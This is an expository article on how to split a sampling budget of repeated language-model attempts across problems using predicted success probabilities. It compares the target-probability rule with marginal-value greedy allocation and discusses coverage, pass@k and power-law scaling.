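# Choosing how many attempts to spend on each problem from predicted success probabilities

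## Repeated attempts at problems whose answers can be checked

Repeated sampling can get more correct answers from a language model without retraining it. The model attempts the same problem many times, and a check such as a test suite picks out an attempt that worked. The model draws each next piece of text at random from a probability distribution, so two attempts usually differ, and one may be right where the other is wrong. The temperature setting controls how much the attempts vary.

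Each attempt takes computing time, so someone with many problems and limited computing time has to decide how many attempts to make at each one. The simplest policy is uniform allocation, which gives every problem the same number of attempts. An adaptive allocator instead estimates how likely one attempt is to succeed on each problem and uses those estimates to set the numbers.

### Attempts, verifiers and coverage

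An attempt is one complete, independent solution that the model produces for a problem. Papers also call it a sample, trajectory or rollout. An attempt can be much longer than a single reply. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a model repair bugs in real software projects, and each attempt was a whole session of exchanges between the model and its code-editing tools. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, extends the idea to chains of self-correction and tree searches. Any self-contained procedure counts, as long as repeated runs on the same problem are independent and each succeeds with the same probability.

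That probability is the success probability, p. It depends on the model and the problem, but Singh and Singh (2026) point out in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that it also changes with the resource limit, the program that extracts the final answer and the scorer. An estimate made under one length limit therefore does not carry over to another.

The verifier decides whether an attempt is correct. It is a proof checker for proofs in a formal language such as Lean, a set of unit tests for programs, and an answer key for word problems with known solutions. A learned model can also serve as the verifier, but it is less reliable. The arithmetic below assumes that the verifier makes no errors, which is only approximately true of unit tests.

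Coverage is the expected share of problems with at least one correct attempt. When every problem gets k attempts, the usual name for coverage is pass@k. To measure it, Brown and colleagues used an unbiased formula from work on code generation by Chen and colleagues in 2021. Take N attempts at a problem, of which c are correct, and ask how many ways of picking k of them contain no correct one:

pass@k = 1 − (N − c choose k) / (N choose k), averaged over problems.

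If two of ten attempts are correct and k = 3, then 56 of the 120 possible triples contain only failures, so the estimate is 64/120, or 53%. Treating 2/10 as the true p gives 49%, and this shortcut is too low on average. The formula works only when k is no larger than N.

When no verifier is available, a system can use best-of-N, which generates N attempts, scores each with a learned reward model and returns the one with the highest score. A process reward model (PRM) also scores partial solutions. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) treats this score as the probability that the generating model will go on to reach a correct answer. The paper also applies the PRM to the question alone, before the first attempt, so a PRM is one possible source of estimates for an allocator. Such estimates are useful for setting budgets only if they are calibrated, meaning that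 about 30% of attempts succeed on problems with a predicted chance of 30%. An overconfident predictor might give a 30% chance to problems on which only 10% of attempts succeed.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose one attempt succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that k of them all fail is the product of k such factors, (1 − p)^k, and the chance of at least one success is what remains:

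1 − (1 − p)^k.

The table gives this chance for four problems of different difficulty.

| p | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 94% | >99.9% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 34% | 81% | 99.9% | >99.9% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 4% | 15% | 47% | >99.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6% | 63% |

If each attempt has a small, independent probability p of success, making 1/p attempts gives about a 63% chance of at least one success.

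If every problem gets 64 attempts, a problem with p = 0.5 has a 99.9% chance of being solved within the first ten, and the other 54 add almost nothing. A problem with p = 0.01 is solved only 47% of the time. For a batch with one problem of each kind, splitting the 128 attempts equally solves 1.47 problems on average, while giving ten to the easy problem and 118 to the hard one solves 1.69.

Some of that waste disappears when the verifier checks each attempt as it arrives, since work on a problem can stop at the first success. The problem with p = 0.5 then uses two attempts on average. Stopping early saves very few attempts on problems the model almost never solves, since at p = 0.0001 a full 64 attempts produce a correct answer only 0.6% of the time. An allocator can avoid these problems only if it has some information about which ones they are.

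### Why independent attempts look correlated

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is reasonable for plain repeated sampling because the prompt and temperature stay the same and nothing carries over from one run to the next. Bae describes the attempts as draws from one fixed distribution, the model's output distribution for that prompt. Once p is known, the ninth attempt has the same chance of success as the first, even after eight failures.

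When p is unknown, each failure lowers the estimated chance that the next attempt will succeed. Suppose a problem is equally likely to have p = 0.5 or p = 0.01. Before any attempt, the chance of success is the average, 25.5%. After one failure, the problem is more likely to be the hard kind, and the chance for the next attempt drops to 17%. After five failures in a row, it is under 3%. The problem's p stays the same throughout, and only the evidence about its value changes. In data pooled from many such problems, it can therefore look as if one failure makes the next more likely.

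Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, measured the two effects separately. They used a public log in which a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, had attempted each of 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times in each of five sessions. If something about a session pushed p up or down, the success rate on a given problem would vary between sessions by more than chance. There was almost no such extra variation, and the correlation between attempts at the same problem, with its difficulty held fixed, was about 0.0007. When they pooled the problems and ignored difficulty, the correlation was 0.40. The raw logs of Brown and colleagues gave values between 0.41 and 0.61 on two mathematics benchmarks. The near-zero figure comes from one model at one temperature, but it is what we would expect from how sampling works.

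Putting a benchmark's average p into the formula therefore overstates coverage. In the two-case example, the average of 25.5% suggests a 95% chance of success within ten attempts, but the correct figure is 55%, the average of the two separate chances, 99.9% and 9.6%. Averaging p first always overstates coverage because (1 − p)^k is convex in p, and the error grows as the problems differ more in difficulty.

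Attempts are not independent when later ones use earlier ones. For this reason, *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) excludes from its analysis self-reflection and code repair guided by error messages. The formula still applies to such procedures if each whole chain, from a fresh start to its final answer, counts as one attempt.

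### How coverage grew with the number of attempts

Brown and colleagues prompted much of the interest in making large numbers of attempts per problem. In 2024 they tested the approach on five tasks: grade-school word problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), formal proofs in Lean (MiniF2F-MATH), programming contests (CodeContests) and bug reports from real software projects (SWE-bench Lite). They sampled up to 10,000 attempts per problem on the first four tasks and 250 on the last. All attempts used the same prompt and settings, and none had access to any other.

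Coverage rose smoothly with more attempts on every task. On SWE-bench Lite, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Weak models gained most in relative terms. With 10,000 attempts, Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on programming contest problems, and the tiny Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. Repeated attempts could also save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for a total of $10.80, while one attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

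The Pythia models solved no programming-contest problems, even with 10,000 attempts. If p is zero, (1 − p)^k stays at 1 however large k is. Producing a correct attempt also did not ensure that it could be identified. On MATH, increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the best method for choosing an answer without a key improved only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

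These models are several generations old and their percentages are out of date, but *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, a 2026 study of geometry problems, shows the same pattern. Going from 8 to 16 attempts on a hard test set raised coverage from 60.32% to 68.93%, but raised the accuracy of the selected answer only from 37.87% to 37.99%. Extra attempts bring their full benefit only when a verifier can recognise the successful ones.

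### From exponential decay to a power law

Brown and colleagues found that an exponentiated power law, coverage ≈ exp(a·k^b), described most of their coverage curves, although it fit some poorly, notably those for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the Lean proofs. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this puzzling because, on a single problem with success probability p per attempt, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which decays exponentially, much faster than a power law. They checked 128 MATH problems with the Pythia models and found exponential decay on each problem but a power law in the average across problems.

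The explanation lies in how difficulty is spread. After k attempts, most of the unsolved problems are those with p below roughly 1/k, because the model has probably solved the rest. How fast the unsolved share shrinks therefore depends on how many problems sit close to zero. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of problems below 1/k is 1/k, and the exact average failure rate is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1),

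a power law, even though every problem in the mix decays exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues proved the general case. If the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1), average failure falls like k^(−b) for large k, and under mild conditions the reverse also holds. A small b means a large pile of very hard problems.

On a single problem with p = 0.01, every 69 further attempts halve the chance that all attempts have failed. On a benchmark with b = 0.5, however, each halving of the unsolved share requires quadrupling the total number of attempts.

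Researchers can fit such a curve to a few attempts per problem and use it to predict the results of a thousand. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues warn against the usual method, which fits a straight line to the logarithms. The points on the line all come from the same samples, they differ in precision, and the power law may begin to hold only at values of k that nobody has sampled. They instead assume that p follows a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) and fit it to the counts of successes, which gave better forecasts on their data.

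Singh and Singh object that any such forecast depends on the assumed shape. They prove that the pooled success counts from n attempts per problem determine coverage up to n attempts but, in general, no further, however many problems the benchmark contains. In four model-and-benchmark combinations from the Brown data, 16 attempts per problem left the failure rate at 1,000 attempts uncertain by a factor of 1.5 to more than 2,600. The uncertainty comes from very hard problems. Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed all 10,000 attempts at 87 of 140 programming-contest problems, and no one can tell from that record whether p is zero or one in a million.

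Even a reliable benchmark curve would be of limited use for dividing a budget among problems. It shows the average benefit of giving every problem the same larger number of attempts, but dividing the budget well requires knowing which problems have p = 0.1 and which have p = 0.0001.

### What an allocator has to decide

Building an allocator involves three decisions, the first of which is the objective. One option is to set the same target probability of success C for every problem, say 95%, and give each problem the fewest attempts that reach it, up to a cap. Another is to maximise expected coverage by giving each next attempt to the problem where it adds most. The two objectives can lead to very different allocations for hard problems. When p is close to zero, an allocator using the target gives the problem the maximum number of attempts, while one maximising coverage may give it none.

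The estimate of p can come from the text of the problem, a PRM's score, a related model's record on the same problem, or the results of the attempts so far. All of these are imperfect, and if the estimate is too high, the allocator assigns too few attempts to reach a fixed target.

The last decision is when to stop. If a verifier checks each attempt, the allocator stops at the first accepted one and only has to choose how many failures to allow before giving up on a problem. Without a verifier, it can't check whether an attempt succeeded, so it has to use some other signal to set the number of attempts for each problem, often before sampling begins.

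## Setting the number of attempts for a target chance of success

The target-probability rule uses the chosen chance of success, C, to set the number of attempts for each problem. Someone who sets C at 95% accepts that up to one problem in twenty will end without a correct attempt, and wants the chance of success to be the same for easy and hard problems.

### Deriving the rule

On a problem with success probability p, N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. To reach the target, that probability must be no more than 1 − C:

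(1 − p)^N ≤ 1 − C.

Taking logarithms gives N·log(1 − p) ≤ log(1 − C). Since log(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, so N must be at least log(1 − C)/log(1 − p). Attempts come in whole numbers, so the result is rounded up:

N = ⌈log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)⌉.

For a predicted success probability of p = 0.1 and a target chance of success of C = 0.95, ln(1 − p) is −0.105 and ln(1 − C) is −2.996. Dividing the second by the first gives 28.4, which rounds up to 29 attempts.

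When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the rule simplifies to N ≈ −ln(1 − C)/p. This gives about 3/p for a 95% target and 4.6/p for a 99% target.

| p | N for C = 0.95 | Approximation | N for C = 0.99 | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 6.0 | 7 | 9.2 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 30.0 | 44 | 46.1 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 299.6 | 459 | 460.5 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 2,995.7 | 4,603 | 4,605.2 |

The approximation is always slightly too high, so using it adds a few unnecessary attempts but still reaches the target. For small p, halving p doubles N. Raising the target from 95% to 99% increases N by only about half, so the total depends much more on the difficulty of the problems than on the exact choice of C.

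If a verifier checks each attempt as it arrives, sampling can stop at the first success. N is then only a limit, and the average number of attempts is (1 − (1 − p)^N)/p. At p = 0.1, the average is 9.5 with a limit of 29 and 9.9 with a limit of 44, so the stricter target adds 0.4 attempts on average instead of 15. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) reports a related pattern for an algorithm that stops adaptively at a target acceptance rate. The algorithm needed about 15% fewer samples than sampling a fixed number at looser targets and 35% fewer at the strictest.

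Making attempts one at a time is slow, however. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) calls it impractical on systems that serve many requests in parallel, where halving the computation is rarely worth doubling the wait. Batches shorten the wait but use more attempts. At p = 0.1 with a limit of 32 attempts, batches of eight take 13.6 attempts over 1.7 rounds on average, while making attempts one at a time takes 9.7 attempts over 9.7 rounds.

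### The published rule and its cap

Park and colleagues call their version instance-adaptive scaling (IAS) and put a cap, N_max, on the number of attempts:

N_IAS = min{⌈log(1 − C)/log(1 − p)⌉, N_max}.

In the best-of-N form, a process reward model (PRM) scores the question, and an adjusted version of that score serves as p. The language model then makes N_IAS complete attempts, and the PRM ranks them to choose an answer. The experiments used a target chance of success of C = 0.99 and a cap of 64 attempts.

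Some cap is necessary because N grows without limit as p approaches zero. The lowest p at which N_max attempts still reach the target is

1 − (1 − C)^(1/N_max),

which is 6.9% for a 99% target and a cap of 64. A problem with p = 0.1 gets 44 attempts and reaches the target. One with p = 0.03 needs 152 but gets 64, which gives it an 86% chance.

All problems with a success probability below 6.9% therefore get the same number of attempts, and none of them reaches the 99% target. If most of a benchmark's problems fall below that threshold, the rule is close to uniform allocation. Park and colleagues saw this on recent problems from the AIME, a hard mathematics competition, where average budgets with calibrated estimates exceeded 90% of the cap. Raising the cap to 256 lowers the threshold to 1.8%, but every problem the model cannot solve then uses four times as many attempts, unless someone removes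 it first.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that giving the hardest problems the maximum is "perhaps erring on the side of optimism". They mention that when p is too low, the system could instead say "I don't know" or pass the problem to a more capable model. Both alternatives need a second threshold, below which the original model makes no attempts. C cannot determine that threshold because it doesn't reflect the resources an attempt uses or the value of a solution.

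A companion paper, *Instance-Adaptive Inference-Time Scaling with Calibrated Process Reward Models*, says that well-calibrated PRMs enable "cost-optimal reasoning", which is true in the narrow sense that no smaller number of attempts reaches C on a given problem. But Bae's comparisons on hard benchmarks suggest that aiming for C on every problem is not the best use of a shared budget.

### When the guarantee holds

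The calculation assumes that p is known. An estimate that is too high leads to too few attempts, but even an estimate that is right on average can leave the chance of success far below the target. The earlier problem was equally likely to have p = 0.5 or p = 0.01. Putting the average into the rule gives 11 attempts for a 95% target, but reaching 95% takes 230.

The formula also requires the attempts to be independent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, warns that samples in real systems are correlated, which makes coverage rise more slowly than the formula predicts. For plain repeated sampling, correlation is probably a smaller problem than uncertainty about p, since Bay and Yearick found almost none between attempts once they held the problem fixed.

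C is the chance that at least one attempt is correct, so the guarantee applies to the final answer only if the selector always picks a correct attempt when there is one. Park and colleagues state this condition in their proof. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) notes that the accuracy of majority voting and reward-model selection levels off well below coverage. A system with C = 0.99 that uses a PRM to choose the answer therefore can't be counted on to reach 99% accuracy, even if every estimate of p is right.

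Finally, the cap must not bind. When Park and colleagues prove a guarantee for estimated probabilities, they set the cap to infinity.

### Partial solutions and beam search

The same rule can control a search that builds solutions step by step. Beam search keeps K partial solutions, called prefixes, and has the model write M possible next steps for each. A PRM scores the K × M results, and the best K go on to the next round. With K = M = 8, as in the experiments by Park and colleagues, each round produces 64 candidates.

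For a prefix, p is the probability that the model will reach a correct final answer if it continues from there. Before the first step, the prefix is empty and p is the ordinary success probability of the problem. A good first step may raise p, and a mistake from which the model rarely recovers brings it close to zero. Kristjan Greenewald, one of the researchers, says in MIT News' *A smarter way for large language models to think about hard problems* that the adaptation "happens on the fly". This applies only to the beam-search versions, because the best-of-N version sets the number of attempts before the first one.

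One version keeps K fixed and changes how many continuations each prefix gets. It takes the lowest success probability among the K prefixes, p_min, finds the total number of continuations needed at that probability, and divides by K:

M_IAS = min{⌈[log(1 − C)/log(1 − p_min)] / K⌉, M_max}.

With eight prefixes, the weakest at p = 0.1, and a 99% target, the round needs 43.7 continuations in total, or 5.5 per prefix. Each prefix therefore gets six, and the round produces 48 candidates instead of 64. If the weakest prefix has p = 0.3, two continuations each are enough. If it has p = 0.05, each prefix needs 12, so a cap of eight cannot guarantee the target.

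The other version fixes M and changes how many prefixes to keep. It ranks them from most to least promising, writes p_k for the success probability of the k-th, and keeps the smallest number that satisfies

log(1 − C)/log(1 − p_k) ≤ k × M, for k from 1 to K.

Suppose M = 8, C = 0.99 and the best two prefixes have p = 0.40 and p = 0.35. Keeping only the best prefix allows eight continuations, but reaching C at p = 0.40 requires just over nine. Keeping two allows 16, which is more than the 10.7 required at p = 0.35, so the search keeps two and drops the rest.

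This test can keep more prefixes than necessary because it applies the last kept prefix's success probability to all of them. If one prefix has p = 0.40 and all the others have p = 0.10, the rule keeps six. The first prefix and one other would be enough, since eight continuations from each give a 99.3% chance of at least one success.

The proofs for both versions assume K × M independent continuations, each carried through to a final answer. Beam search instead adds a short stretch of reasoning, discards some candidates and branches again, so the formulas are better used to set the width of each round than as a guarantee for the whole search. Park and colleagues also branched only once every five steps, because a single search over 500 problems took about ten hours on their hardware.

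### Choosing the target and the cap

Park and colleagues tried values of C from about 12% to 99.3% and found no "sweet spot", since accuracy tended to keep rising with the budget. They chose 99% as a reasonable balance. Choosing C also requires knowing how much a solved problem is worth, which a curve of accuracy against budget doesn't show.

Let v be the value of a solved problem and c the cost of one attempt. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) calculates c by multiplying the average number of tokens in the prompt and output (the units of text for which providers charge) by the token price, then adding any charges for outside tools. The total should also include the cost of verification. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) counts one model call and a set number of verifier calls for every attempt.

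If all attempts run before anyone checks them, the attempt that follows the first k adds p(1 − p)^k to the chance of success. It is worth making as long as v·p(1 − p)^k is at least c. Ignoring rounding, this stops at a success chance of

C = 1 − c/(v·p),

so the best target depends on p. If a solution is worth $10 and an attempt costs 5 cents, the numbers are as follows.

| p | Attempts worth making | Chance of success | Attempts for a fixed 95% target |
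|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 99% | 5 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 95% | 29 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 50% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0% | 2,995 |

With a fixed 95% target, attempts on the problem with p = 0.01 cost $14.95 and return $9.50 on average. Using the same target C for every problem makes sense when users have been promised the same reliability on each one, but is hard to justify when the aim is to get the most value from the computation.

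If a verifier checks each attempt before the next begins and p is known, the expected value of another attempt is always v·p, however many have failed. The expected cost of a correct solution is c/p, which *Cost-of-Pass* measures. If c/p is less than v, it is worth continuing until the problem is solved, and if it is more, it is not worth starting. In the example, c/p equals v when p = 0.5%.

A cap is still useful because the estimate of p may be wrong. One simple choice is v/c attempts, or 200 in the example, which limits the loss on any problem to the value of one solution. A problem at the dividing line would still have a 63% chance of being solved within that limit.

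Some caps are based on experience with a particular system. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) ran proof attempts in sets of four and stopped a set when one run succeeded or the four had together spent $12. The researchers chose that amount because the model's reasoning tended to diverge beyond it. That is a reason to cut long runs short, but it gives little evidence about whether a fresh start would succeed.

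The same cost comparison can show when to pass a problem to a stronger model. At 5 cents an attempt and p = 0.01, a correct solution costs $5 on average. With a stronger model that costs 50 cents an attempt and succeeds 40% of the time, the average is $1.25, so an allocator that compares only the price per attempt would choose the wrong model.

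## Dividing a fixed budget across problems

The target-probability rule is designed to give every problem the same chance of success, however many attempts that takes in total. Someone who runs a benchmark or works through a backlog of bug reports usually has a fixed amount of computing time instead, enough for, say, an average of 16 attempts per problem, and wants to solve as many problems as possible with it.

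Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Learning How Hard to Think*, treat this as an optimisation problem for language models. When every attempt is either right or wrong, it becomes

maximise Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^kᵢ], subject to Σ kᵢ = S.

Here kᵢ is the number of attempts at problem i, which may be zero, and S is the total budget. The first sum is the expected number of solved problems, and dividing it by the number of problems gives coverage. The allocator is given every p and sets every kᵢ before sampling begins. The task changes if a verifier checks each attempt as it arrives, because the attempts left over from solved problems can then go to other problems.

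### The value of the next attempt

After k attempts at a problem, one more raises the chance of at least one success by

(1 − p)^k − (1 − p)^(k+1) = p(1 − p)^k.

*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same derivation. Intuitively, an extra attempt matters only if the first k all fail, which has probability (1 − p)^k, and the new one succeeds, which has probability p.

On any one problem, this value shrinks by a factor of 1 − p with every attempt. Across problems that have all had k attempts, it rises with p until p = 1/(k + 1) and then falls, because its derivative with respect to p is (1 − p)^(k−1) × [1 − (k + 1)p]. The first attempt is therefore worth most on the easiest problem. If every problem has already had nine attempts, the tenth is worth most at p = 0.1, where it adds 0.039 to the expected number of solved problems. It adds only 0.001 at p = 0.5, where one of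 the first nine has almost certainly worked, and 0.005 at p = 0.005, where it will probably fail like the others.

The marginal-value rule gives each next attempt to the problem where p(1 − p)^k is currently largest, where k is the number of attempts that problem already has, and stops when the budget of S attempts runs out. This greedy rule maximizes the expected number of solved problems because a low-value attempt never opens up a better one later. Suppose each problem has a list of the values of its first attempt, its second and so on. The expected number of solved problems under any allocation is the sum of the entries it takes from the tops of these lists. No S entries can add up to more than the S largest, and the greedy rule picks exactly those because every list runs from large to small. Damani and colleagues reach the same conclusion through matroids, a class of mathematical structures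 on which greedy selection is always optimal.

The proof depends on diminishing returns, which hold for coverage but not for every measure of success. Nguyen (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning*, uses the same greedy rule in a system that picks its final answer by majority vote, and cautions that coverage is only a stand-in for the vote's accuracy. If a model gives the right answer 10% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, more attempts raise coverage but also make the vote more likely to be wrong.

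### Three problems and thirty attempts

Take three problems with p = 0.5, 0.1 and 0.005, and a budget of 30 attempts. The first three attempts go to the easy problem, where they add 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to the expected number of problems solved. The fourth goes to the middle problem, where it adds 0.1. In total, the easy problem gets six attempts and the middle one gets 24, the last of which adds 0.0089. The hardest problem gets none, because even its first attempt would add only 0.005.

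This allocation has a 98% chance of solving the easy problem and a 92% chance of solving the middle one, for an expected total of 1.90 problems solved. Giving each problem ten attempts yields an expected total of 1.70.

A target of C = 0.95 would need 5, 29 and 598 attempts, far more than the budget of 30. Meeting the budget requires lowering the cap to about 12 or 13. The three problems then get roughly 5, 12 and 13 attempts, for an expected total of 1.75 problems solved. The 13 attempts at the hardest problem raise its chance of success from zero to 6%. Moving 12 of them to the middle problem would raise that problem's chance from 72% to 92%.

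The hardest problem gets nothing because the same attempts are worth more on the other two. This result depends on both the budget and the other problems. If all three problems had p = 0.005, each would get ten attempts, and uniform allocation would be optimal. As the budget grows, each further attempt at the easier problems adds less, until an attempt at the hardest one adds more. The 37th attempt is the first to go to the hardest problem, and from the 68th onwards it has had more attempts than either of the others.

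| Budget | Marginal-value rule | Expected solved | Target-probability rule, capped | Expected solved | Uniform, expected solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 / 24 / 0 | 1.90 | 5 / 12 / 13 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| 90 | 8 / 31 / 51 | 2.18 | 5 / 29 / 56 | 2.17 | 2.10 |
| 300 | 9 / 41 / 250 | 2.70 | 5 / 29 / 266 | 2.66 | 2.39 |

With 30 attempts, the target-probability rule achieves about a quarter of the possible improvement over uniform allocation. It achieves 80% with 90 attempts and 87% with 300. The problems and the rule are the same in all three rows.

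### A closed form for the optimum

The greedy rule is easy to run, but a formula shows more clearly how the best number of attempts depends on difficulty. Let r = −ln(1 − p), which is close to p when p is small. The chance that k attempts all fail is then e^(−rk). If k can be fractional, the chance of success rises with k at the rate r·e^(−rk).

At the optimum, this rate must be the same for every problem that gets any attempts. Otherwise, moving some effort from a problem with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would help. Call the common rate λ. Setting r·e^(−rk) = λ and solving for k gives k = ln(r/λ)/r. When r is no larger than λ, even the first bit of effort is worth too little, and the best k is zero. Bae gives the two cases as one formula:

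k* = max(0, ln(r/λ)/r).

λ works like a price, since a problem gets another attempt only if the attempt is worth at least that much. The budget determines it. A lower λ means more attempts in total, so a computer can find the right value by repeatedly halving an interval. For the three problems and 30 attempts, λ is 0.0087, and the formula gives 6.3, 23.7 and 0 attempts, very close to the greedy answer in whole numbers.

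As problems get easier, k* stays at zero until r = λ, climbs to a maximum of 1/(eλ) at r = eλ, and then declines. At λ = 0.0087, a problem with p below 0.87% gets no attempts. A problem with p of about 2.3% gets the most, 42, while one with p = 0.1 gets 24 and one with p = 0.5 gets 6. Harder problems therefore get more attempts only while p is above its value at the peak. A larger budget lowers λ and moves the peak towards harder problems, so the problem with p = 0.005 gets the most attempts once the budget is large enough.

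Nguyen states a version for whole numbers, which can be used to check any finished allocation. The allocation is optimal if there is a threshold such that the last attempt at each problem was worth at least that much and the next would be worth no more. For 6, 24 and 0 attempts, any threshold between 0.0080 and 0.0089 meets this condition.

### Earlier uses of the principle

This mathematics is older than language models. Search theory grew out of anti-submarine work in the Second World War and is about where to look for a hidden object when time is limited. Koopman published the basic solution in *The Theory of Search* (1957), and de Guenin extended it in *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (1961). Richardson's review, *Search Theory* (1986), describes a case in which the best plan covers a disk around the object's most likely position and ignores everything outside it. The disk expands as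 search time increases. Crowdsourcing researchers reached a similar rule for paying people to label data. In *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling* (2014), Chen, Lin and Zhou advise setting aside a few highly ambiguous items when money is short and spending it on less difficult ones. Bae cites both traditions and does not claim that the principle is new.

### How the rules compare on real workloads

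Bae's November 2026 preprint measures how much the choice of rule matters on mathematics and programming problems. For the main comparison, Bae replayed recorded attempts offline, mostly the 10,000 per problem that Brown and colleagues published. Bae treated the share of correct attempts in each problem's record as its true p and calculated the coverage each rule would reach with an average of 16 attempts per problem and at least one on each.

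Every rule used the true values of p, so no rule could do badly because of a poor estimate. The "oracle" is the marginal-value rule. The target-probability rule used C = 0.95 and the highest cap the budget allowed. Another rule made the number of attempts proportional to 1 − p. A third sorted the problems into three equal groups by difficulty and gave them attempts in the ratio 21 : 30 : 45, with the most for the hardest group. The last three columns of the table show how much of the oracle's gain over uniform allocation each rule captured. A negative figure means the rule did worse than uniform allocation.

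| Workload | Mean p | 16 × mean p | Oracle's gain (points of coverage) | Target-probability rule | Proportional to 1 − p | Three tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Pythia-1.4B | 0.013 | 0.2 | 8.4 | 0% | −1% | −34% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 0.074 | 1.2 | 6.0 | 2% | 2% | −16% |
| MATH, Gemma-2B | 0.093 | 1.5 | 7.4 | 13% | 6% | −34% |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 0.268 | 4.3 | 6.3 | 50% | 40% | 15% |
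| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 0.479 | 7.7 | 7.6 | 74% | 61% | 32% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 0.768 | 12.3 | 1.9 | 93% | 71% | 28% |

The result for Pythia is zero because the cap of 16 attempts applies whenever p is below 17%. This is true of almost every problem for that model, so the rule turns into uniform allocation. The rule based on 1 − p fails for a similar reason, because values of 0.99 and 0.999 lead to almost the same number of attempts. The tiers do worse because they take attempts away from the few problems the model could solve.

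On GSM8K, at the other end of the table, the target-probability rule captures 93% of the oracle's gain, but that gain is smaller, so the rule adds only about 1.8 points. On MATH with Llama-3-8B, it captures 50% of the gain, or about 3 points, and the marginal-value rule would add another 3.

The budget multiplied by the mean p, which is the average number of correct attempts per problem under uniform allocation, separates these cases well. The target-probability rule captured at least half of the gain on every workload where this product was 4 or more, and at most 13% where it was 1.5 or less. No workload fell in between. Bae's comparison covers only a few related workloads, several of which share a benchmark, so these figures are rough guides for a new workload. A mean can also hide a mixture of trivial and impossible problems. A more direct check is to find λ for the planned budget and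 calculate the share of problems on the hard side of the peak, those with r below eλ. On Bae's workloads, this share predicted the results no better than the mean did.

Average difficulty matters here because each attempt either succeeds or fails. In *When Does Reallocating a Sampling Budget Pay?*, Bae (2026) studied programs that look for short delivery routes, where every attempt returns a route of some length. Bae found that the gain from reallocating attempts depended on how much difficulty varied between problems, not on the average difficulty.

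### When the estimates are imperfect

In practice, nobody knows the true values of p, so in a second test Bae estimated them from a similar model's results on the same problems. The marginal-value rule then beat uniform allocation by 3.3 to 6.6 points on MATH with the Pythia models and by 2.6 points on CodeContests with Llama-3-8B. On CodeContests with Llama-3-70B, its results ranged from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 0.1. The target-probability rule roughly matched uniform allocation, and the tiers lost up to 3.1 points. When the only information was MATH's official difficulty level, all the rules beat uniform allocation by about 0.7 points.

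The marginal-value rule's weakness is that it depends heavily on distinguishing very small probabilities from zero. Suppose the hardest of the three problems in the example is impossible, but its predicted success probability is p = 0.01. With a budget of 90, the rule wastes 55 attempts on it, while uniform allocation would waste only 30.

Damani and colleagues saw this happen with a learned predictor on programming problems, half of which their model never solved. Their greedy allocator beat uniform allocation when the budget averaged fewer than eight attempts per problem, but did worse than uniform allocation at high budgets. They attribute the loss to small prediction errors, such as predicting a 1% success rate for a problem whose true rate is zero. A coarser version, which grouped problems with similar predictions and gave each problem in a group the same number of attempts, beat uniform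 allocation at every budget. Because impossible problems were grouped with unlikely ones, an error in a single prediction could not give that problem a large share of the budget.

### Should harder problems get more attempts?

Many published methods assume that the hardest problems should get the most attempts. Bae surveyed 221 papers on dividing computation unevenly among inputs and found at least 13 that do this with no provision for giving up on hopeless problems, including the instance-adaptive scaling of Park and colleagues. Most of the 221 divide something other than repeated attempts, such as the length of the model's reasoning, so the 13 make up a larger share of the relevant papers than of the whole survey. In a first, unchecked reading, 46 papers allocated repeated attempts and stated how the number should vary with difficulty, and 32 of those gave more to harder problems.

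These counts are approximate, and Bae treats 13 as a rough lower bound. An automated process decided which papers to include, and a language model proposed the final verdicts for Bae to review. A second coder classified 50 of the papers without seeing the first results and agreed with them on 41, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance.

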